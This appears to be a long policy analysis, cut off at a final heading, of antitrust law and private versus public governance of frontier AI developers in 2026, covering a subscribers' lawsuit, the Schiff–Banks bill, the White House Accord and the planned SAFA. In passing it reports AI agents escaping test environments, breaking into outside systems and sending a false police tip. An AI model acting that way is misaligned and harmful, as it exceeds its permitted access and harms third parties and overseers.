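Agreements on common tests usually fall under the rule of reason, because companies that agree on how to measure a danger can still compete on their results and on how they respond to them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies, and limits the damages they may have to pay. SAFA, the planned standards body, might be able to use that law, although Holland & Knight describe its protection as only partial for pacing agreements.

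A standards body can still break the law if rival companies take control of it. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private safety association and vote against its expected approval of plastic pipe, a competing product. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused them the immunity that protects companies when they lobby a government. AI companies would face a similar claim if they wrote a test to keep out open-weight models and could not justify it on technical grounds.

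Common release conditions are harder to classify. If companies agree not to sell any model with a certain hacking skill until it passes a safety test, they can still compete to pass it first. If they agree that every such model must wait ninety days, they no longer compete on speed, and the agreement looks much more like a limit on output. Just Security gives an example in which the aim is security. Chinese companies have copied the abilities of US models by training their own models on the US models' answers, a method called distillation. US companies might slow this by selling new models only to trusted customers at first. That would fail if one company sold freely, so they would have to act together, and according to Just Security, a court might condemn that outright.

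An agreed slowdown carries the greatest antitrust risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a plaintiff can describe a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Regulators have brought such cases outside AI. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big US carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' agreement on quality standards for the fluid used to clean the exhaust.

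The companies in both of those cases held back a technology that made their products cleaner, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that they consider dangerous. They could therefore argue that no court has enough experience of such agreements to condemn them outright. That argument might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to explain how slower progress helped competition.

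### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Their lawyers want to represent paying users across the United States. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the subscribers filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

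The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they trace the talks back to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that senior staff signed in July. They object to rivals acting together without an exemption, but not to a company slowing down alone for safety or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took much the same view in the engineers' case in 1978.

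The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the companies' fears about the technology. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-driven companies controlled its safety. He disagrees with Amodei about who should be trusted to slow it down.

The weakest part of the case seems to be the evidence of an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by several companies is not enough. Altman promised outside evaluators in his reply to Amodei, which would not reduce anyone's output, and Musk's reply was three words long. Neither reply included a limit or a date. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult when nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

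The plaintiffs may be able to use a statement that Anthropic made before the September essay. The company wrote, in an essay on recursive self-improvement that the US legal site Lawfare analysed, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A court could read this as a policy proposal to the world, or as an offer that competitors needed only to accept. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the companies' private messages to each other, which would show how far the talks had gone.

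None of the four companies had responded to the allegations by 19 September. A court must triple the damages in a successful private antitrust claim, so even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep staff out of future meetings.

### Whether safety talks need a waiver

Amodei expected the legal problem and wrote that the government need not take part in talks about pacing but would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In such a waiver, the FTC or the Justice Department could only promise not to sue. That would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, because only Congress can take away their right to do so under federal law.

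OpenAI doubted that a waiver was necessary. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than they appear to, because Lehane was discussing safety talks, which are mostly lawful already, while Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which may well be unlawful.

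Current and former officials have mostly taken OpenAI's side. Mondaq reports that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. None of the three said that an agreed slowdown would be lawful.

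The case for a waiver, or at least for clearer guidance, is that uncertainty about antitrust law stops even lawful cooperation. An earlier Lawfare article argued that even the perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies. Just Security reports that developers' employees, speaking off the record, often cite their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason they don't collaborate more. The best public evidence is the testimony of Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Their caution is understandable, since countering it might mean agreeing on which customers to cut off, and courts judge rivals harshly when they jointly refuse to deal with someone.

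This evidence comes largely from interested parties. The Just Security article discloses that its writers had drafted a legislative proposal, and companies may prefer to blame the law than admit that they don't want to help a rival. The article also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites the tests as an example of how legal uncertainty can limit cooperation, but secrecy about unreleased products would also explain why they were left out.

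Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield proposed a different solution in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They examined the forms of cooperation that AI researchers had suggested, mainly under European Union law, and concluded that some could conflict with it. They advised companies to design cooperation to reduce that risk, which would make it less dependent on an exemption. Much of lawyers' current advice is similar. Mondaq tells companies to define a project narrowly, exchange as little commercial information as possible and let each participant make its own decisions. A joint test can meet those conditions, but a binding limit on the pace of development cannot, because it is meant to replace each company's own decision.

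Better guidance would help with any cooperation short of such a limit. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and opened an inquiry into new ones in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) argued that unclear rules are hardest on small companies, for which even an unjustified investigation may be too expensive to risk. Smaller companies could therefore benefit from clear rules on cooperation but lose from an exemption that only the leading companies used.

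By October the Justice Department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq. Meanwhile, a company can ask the department whether it would sue over a specific plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommended this for companies cooperating on defence against AI-assisted hacking, so that their coalition would not become a front for a cartel. The answer often takes months, which is too long to wait before sharing a warning about a flaw that attackers could use the next day.

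### The Schiff–Banks bill

Two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, proposed a statutory exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information or help with a listed risk. Although its official title refers to sharing information about risks, it would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce a listed risk. This second protection would cover much of what Amodei means by pacing.

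The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Self-improvement by AI counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. An agreement to slow down to preserve jobs would get no protection.

The bill contains several safeguards against misuse:

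- A company that claims the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith, and that no more than an insubstantial part of what it did served another purpose.
- Companies that receive information would need internal controls on its use.
- Before an agreed delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction.
- The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies had met the other conditions.

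The proof required of companies answers part of Ferguson's objection, since a company could not easily defend a delay that also protected its market share. However, the text leaves two gaps that matter to smaller rivals. First, its statement that the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts applies only to exchanges of information. For agreed delays, customers and competitors would have to rely on the test of purpose. Second, the notices to the Justice Department would be secret, so a small company might never learn that the leaders had agreed to hold back, and the department would not have to approve the agreement before it took effect.

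The bill's progress is hard to follow because its sponsors also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. It is unclear whether the exemption survived those negotiations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that companies also asked Congress and regulators in October for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

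The 2015 cybersecurity exemption was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Without an extension, even the safest kind of talk would lose its clearest protection. The House version of the defence bill would extend the exemption to 2035. In early November the House had passed that version, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. No final text appears to have been published by early December.

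The elections of 3 November may change the bill's prospects. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, and they take control on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Schiff and Banks would have to reintroduce theirs, this time with Schiff in the majority.

### Whether the Accord protects its signatories

The White House Accord states that the companies "will meet regularly". The President's signature on it does not remove the legal risk for executives who attend those meetings, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary document. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1940, holding that federal officials' acquiescence gave no immunity to oil companies that had fixed prices.

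Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows rivals to make a voluntary agreement that the President has initiated, and gives them an antitrust defence if they keep to its terms. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman and find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would do. The government must publish the agreement and hold the meetings in public unless defence or confidentiality requires otherwise.

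Trump has used this procedure twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. The Accord does not appear to have gone through it. Under the procedure, smaller rivals could read the agreement and attend many of the meetings, which the Schiff–Banks bill would not allow. The companies might not want the publicity, since much of the information they could usefully share concerns weaknesses in their own models.

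The signatories run little antitrust risk while they discuss internal controls and outside audits. The risk would grow if they discussed release dates or the size of the next training run. Ferguson attended the lunch where the companies signed, according to AI Central, and this administration is unlikely to sue over meetings that it asked for. Its successor might sue, and so might customers. Customers generally have four years to bring a claim, so they could sue in 2030 over something that executives agreed at a meeting in December 2026.

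## The case that only governments can do this

Ferguson and the subscribers who sued fear that rival AI developers could cooperate too well. Other critics doubt that companies can make cooperation work without governments. They argue that developers can copy the forms of diplomacy, such as delegations, joint texts and signing ceremonies, but lack a public mandate, the power to bind their successors, a right to inspect each other and the means to punish anyone who breaks a promise.

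### What companies lack

A foreign minister negotiates for a whole country, including people who voted against the government, and voters can remove that government. An AI company answers mainly to its owners, although its decisions also affect people who neither own shares in it nor use its products. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, asked whether such companies are the right ones to make decisions with broad social and political consequences, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Steele argues that a self-regulatory organisation (a private body that sets and enforces an industry's rules) could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it.

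A ratified treaty binds a country after an election until the new government formally withdraws, while a company's managers can drop a voluntary promise whenever they change their minds. In 2025, OpenAI's managers allowed themselves to relax safety requirements if a competitor did. Rival companies could sign a contract that a court would enforce against future managers, but a contract to hold back models carries the greatest antitrust risk.

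Governments also reverse policies that their predecessors made without legislation. On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI risks, and his administration later cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. The argument about successors therefore supports statutes and treaties, but not every government action.

The White House Accord provides for inspection, but each company may choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor needs no particular qualifications and nobody has to publish the results, according to Mondaq's analysis of the text. The Accord also contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. When reporters asked how the administration would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved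 homicide to a police website in Philadelphia, the White House described notification as "not optional", although none of the Accord's four layers of control requires a company to notify the government of anything.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". He said it gives the companies a lot of freedom at a time when new generations of models arrive only weeks apart and serious safety problems lie ahead. His view deserves weight because he has seen how such a company makes safety decisions, though he did not describe a case in which the lack of a law changed a decision.

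A dispute at his old company shows one thing a law could add. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If a law protected whistleblowers, a court or agency could hear both sides, whereas under a voluntary accord the employer makes the final decision. Steele similarly worries that internal teams and hired evaluators may come under pressure from the company they are assessing.

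Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC who now co-directs the non-profit AI Now, goes further, saying that technology companies have consistently failed to regulate themselves. She also says the Accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments AI companies made under Biden. If she is right, the companies' voluntary promises have become vaguer over three years.

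### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI. The letter came after several companies disclosed that their models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

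The signatories recommend that organisations that build, use or test models capable of cyberattacks contain them much more securely, and at first disconnect them from the internet by default. They say an international body should then standardise safer ways of giving such models more access, and keep a record of containment failures. Companies would have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

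The letter is weaker support for government control than some of the coverage suggested. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the scientists, from 34 countries, considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient, and it contrasted their proposal with the Accord. But the letter mentions neither the Accord nor voluntary commitments. The scientists want the body set up "in consultation with governments" and with experts in AI and cybersecurity, which leaves open who would found and fund it. Their third recommendation does imply public power, because a company that would rather hide an accident will report it only if someone can penalise it for staying silent.

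Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not threats to human existence. The signatories could largely accept this, since they describe the incidents partly as lapses in standard cybersecurity practice. Inspectors and accident registers are also good at reducing engineering failures. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

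### What the SEC adds to FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA would have no government oversight, although the companies first wanted it, and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA has both government oversight and enforcement powers, and they come from a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

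Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker who dislikes its rules can't resign and keep trading. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. It must submit new rules to the SEC, which asks for public comment and can reject the rules. A broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can punish it for neglecting its duties.

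The SEC has used that last power. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and let them profit at investors' expense. Their self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (whose work FINRA took over in 2007), failed to stop them. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million on better policing. If SAFA's founders all wanted to ignore one of its rules, no outside body would have the SEC's power to intervene.

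Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards developed by the industry. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it. Better Markets expects an AI equivalent without an agency behind it to be even weaker. Public regulators can fail too. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm before his investment fraud collapsed in 2008, and neither detected the fraud.

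US courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not allow a private body to use such power unsupervised. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by law professor Kevin Frazier on whether a similar body for AI would survive the same objection.

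If membership in SAFA is voluntary, the constitutional problem mostly disappears, but a company can leave as soon as a rule becomes expensive. If Congress makes membership compulsory, SAFA can enforce its rules against unwilling companies, but a public agency will probably have to supervise it.

### What the NRC adds to the nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry is a harder test of this claim, because its private regulator has earned a good reputation without any legal power over its members. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the utilities that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) explains that the utilities were willing to judge each other because they believed another serious accident at any plant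 would turn the public and the government against them all.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other utilities visits each plant and grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. Executives don't like to come last in front of their peers, and a low grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

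Peer pressure did not always work on its own. Rees recounts how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its management, and within months the company's president and chief executive had both left. INPO's opinion carried more weight once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

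The NRC also sets minimum standards that no utility can negotiate away, bases its own inspectors at every plant and publishes their findings. The inspectors are in a similar position to the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI are admitting, except that a utility cannot remove them.

An accident at one AI developer can hurt the others to some extent. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the FTC confirmed an investigation that also covered Anthropic and other companies. But AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to operate, so they don't risk losing one because of a rival's accident. They also compete more fiercely than nuclear utilities did in 1979, when most US utilities had a regional monopoly and lost no customers by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor.

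After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered whether the model would work in a more competitive industry. It recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute like INPO, but as a supplement to stronger public regulation.

### The reply

Defenders of private rules can accept all of this and still object that there is no good public regulator for AI, at least in the United States. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no federal law specifically governs these models and that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but the plan stalled. Several bills are before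 Congress, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Robinson wants hard law because new models arrive every few weeks. If they do, a law that takes two years will miss many of them, which is a reason to have something else in the meantime.

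Governments can act faster when they choose to. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, without the hearings or published reasons that ordinary regulation involves. This quick action, taken without a statute, gave the public little more protection than a private agreement would have.

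Other governments are doing more. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan the Australian government announced on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date. In the United States, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

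Smaller countries can't shut down an American laboratory, but they can keep it out of their markets. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit only AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Such a group would have a sanction that SAFA lacks, although each member would have to do without the best models if the company that makes them refused these conditions.

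The argument from knowledge is stronger. According to Mondaq's analysis, frontier developers may understand their systems better than any regulator does, and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging the laboratories' safeguards. 李 reports that some members of SAFA's working group think the Commerce Department's testing centre may lack the resources to test increasingly complex models.

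A shortage of expertise in government is a reason to involve companies, but not to leave regulators out, since FINRA and INPO both combine industry knowledge with public power. The shortage is also partly a result of policy. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models, but until October the Trump administration was blocking US laboratories from giving it early access to their models.

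Private rules can also prepare the way for law. The Accord states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar sequence in the summer. According to the Chinese news site ScienceNet, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and approval would later become compulsory.

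The nuclear industry offers a precedent for turning a private standard into law. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training plant staff. The NRC relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes until 1990, when a federal appeals court held that Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule three years later, and utilities could satisfy it with programmes that INPO had accredited. But the industry already had a public regulator that could make the standard law, and the regulator did so only after a lawsuit.

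Companies may also try to shape the law that replaces their promises. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. The draft goes well beyond the Accord by requiring safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered evaluators. But only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge, and only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws.

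After critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft. On 30 November, Amodei published principles for a law that would let the government block models that independent tests found unsafe, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes a reply from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Amodei at least agree that legislation is needed.

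### Evidence that would count for each side

The best evidence for private rules would be a penalty that hurt one of the companies that wrote them. For example, SAFA might find that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had broken its reporting rules, publish the finding and make the company delay a model. If the company complied and stayed a member, it would be hard to argue that companies cannot discipline each other. The penalty would count for less if a regulator had already threatened the company, because it would then resemble INPO's late success at Peach Bottom. A penalty against a small company that had no part in writing the rules would prove little, and might support the charge that the leaders use standards to burden their rivals.

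The opposing view would gain support if a founder broke a rule without consequences, or left when a rule became burdensome. A SAFA that still had no penalties a year after its launch would also support it, because the founders would have had time to agree on some. So would the discovery that a company had received an auditor's warning under the Accord, kept it secret and ignored it.

Governments have to meet the same standard. If California never penalises a developer that conceals an incident, or Australia's plan never becomes law, critics of the Accord will have shown only that hard law would be better if someone passed and enforced it. Their case would be much stronger if a leading developer were fined for hiding a containment failure and the others then reported incidents more promptly.

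## How the channels were set up

People who fear a cartel and people who want a regulator both have reason to ask who starts these talks. If companies set up channels on their own, a government can leave some of the work to them, though it should monitor what they agree. If companies act only under government pressure, the channels may weaken when that pressure ends. Enough is public about three channels to compare how they began.

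| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Promises to the White House, July 2023 | A stalled executive order and safety incidents, summer 2026 | Containment failures and a cancelled release, September 2026 |
| Convener | Four companies | Three companies, reportedly at the White House's suggestion | President Trump |
| Who spoke for the firms | One chief executive and three senior policy figures | Unnamed delegates, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist in public | Mostly chief executives |
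| Written text | A public announcement | A reported list of functions, unpublished | One public page |
| Who runs it | Its own staff | Nobody yet | Each company, with a federal task force setting dates |
| Evidence | On the record | Mostly unnamed sources | On the record |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, the same four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards and practices for AI safety.

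The two documents came out within a week of each other. The White House asked companies to work towards "information sharing among companies and governments", and the FMF's founders used the same words for one of their three areas of work in the first year. The founders did not mention the White House commitments, but they credited the American and British governments, the European Union, the G7 and others with important work on AI and offered to support it.

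The FMF was probably not the White House's creation alone. Four companies are unlikely to settle a new body's aims, entry conditions and governing structure in five days, so they had probably started before 21 July. They had also discussed the commitments with officials beforehand and may have suggested the forum themselves. But the government's interest was older than either document. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies that went on to found the FMF. Of the three others that made the same promise in July, Amazon and Meta joined only in 2024.

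The White House promise explains why the forum appeared that week better than it explains who founded it. Business ties may also explain the choice of founders. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and Google had bought a stake in Anthropic earlier that year, so each of the two smaller companies already had dealings with a larger one.

Dario Amodei spoke for Anthropic in the announcement. The other three companies chose executives whose work includes dealing with governments: Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs; Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. These choices fit a body that the companies presented partly as a way to help policymakers, but they do not show who did the negotiating.

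The founders gave the FMF four aims: to advance safety research, to identify good practices, to share knowledge with governments and others, and to support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. An organisation could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to help with joint projects. The founders defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, including the founders' own, so members would have to use their judgement about whom to admit. The "strong commitment" criterion gave them more discretion.

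When the FMF was announced, it had no charter, budget or staff. The founders promised to arrange a charter and funding over the following months, led by a working group and an executive board, with guidance from an advisory board. In October 2023 they appointed Chris Meserole, who had directed work on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, as executive director. They also announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, to which charitable donors contributed. The size of that fund doesn't show how much the companies spend on the FMF itself.

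The FMF became a non-profit supported by its member companies. Because it is legally separate from them, it can hire people, sign contracts and hold documents that one rival might hesitate to give directly to another. It was slow to start its most sensitive task, sharing information. The founders had planned "trusted, secure mechanisms" for this in the first year, but the members did not sign an agreement on it until March 2025, twenty months after the launch.

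### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA began as a proposal for something closer to a public body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a new American organisation to check the most advanced models before developers release them. He thought industry should provide most of the funding, which would have to be large enough to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale tests. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies' work grew out of his proposal. According to The National, Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, but he still chairs Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy.

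The White House's own plan for a regulator stalled at the stage of a draft executive order. 李 and Stan both draw on The Information's report, but 李 attributes the halt to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan attributes it to a lack of support within the administration. Both may be right, since objections from such powerful executives could have swayed officials.

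The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. If so, officials chose a middle course between setting up a regulator and leaving the companies alone. This would have suited the administration because it avoided a fight with Meta and Nvidia and left the companies to find out which rules they could accept.

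The talks probably began in August or earlier, since OpenAI's Chris Lehane said publicly on 15 September that they had been going on for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Nobody has reported when the White House sent its message, so it could have started the talks or merely encouraged them.

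Most of what is known about SAFA's design comes from one article The Information published on 24 September. Many outlets have repeated its details, but they all relied on the same unnamed people, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified the report independently.

The reported functions would fill gaps in promises that the companies have already made. At the Seoul summit in 2024, for example, developers promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below it. Each company chose its own level and method of measurement. To make this promise concrete, SAFA might specify which dangers every company must set a level for and what evidence shows that a model is below it. An outsider could then compare two companies' claims, which is hard now.

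Rules on reporting incidents would have to define an incident. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the London law firm Fladgate, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI agents had acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. If SAFA required a report on every case, there would be too many to read. If it asked only about cases that caused damage, it might miss a harmless escape that was an early sign of a dangerous one. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty and collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, but airlines have had decades to agree on what counts as a near miss.

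SAFA would also accredit auditors and support outside testing of models before release. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models before release.

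According to 李, some members of the working group wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but the group had not settled how to divide the work or avoid duplication. One option would be to divide it by the information each body can access. A government centre can use classified information about nuclear and biological weapons, which a private body would find hard to obtain. SAFA could pay higher salaries and might be better placed to test for faults that take little secret knowledge to detect, such as a model escaping its test environment. A clear division would help developers, because similar tests by two bodies would take up staff time and delay releases.

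The government may since have moved its part of testing to the White House. The contents list of thezvi's *AI #190*, a weekly blog post from October, includes the entry "CAISSI to White House". If this refers to CAISI under a new name, SAFA would have to negotiate its share of testing with the President's staff instead of the Commerce Department.

The reported candidates for SAFA's posts suggest that the companies want it to be acceptable to both Republicans and Democrats. For chief executive or chair, the working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific advisers, it considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits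 on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

Barnes would bring experience of judging these companies from outside. Christiano knows both the government's testing and OpenAI's affairs, so he might help with the overlap, but he would be advising a body meant to hold OpenAI to its promises while helping to govern the foundation linked to it. Perhaps neither will be chosen. The working group had not formally approached some of the people on the list, and The Information's sources did not know whether all of them were still being considered. A company can also give a name to the press to see who objects.

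One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that a new body would solve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating an organisation. The FMF's history gives this some support, since it took twenty months to go from an announced intention to an agreement on sharing information. By 4 December 2026 no news report had named a leader for SAFA, but its founders were aiming to launch by early 2027 and were not yet late.

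### The White House Accord

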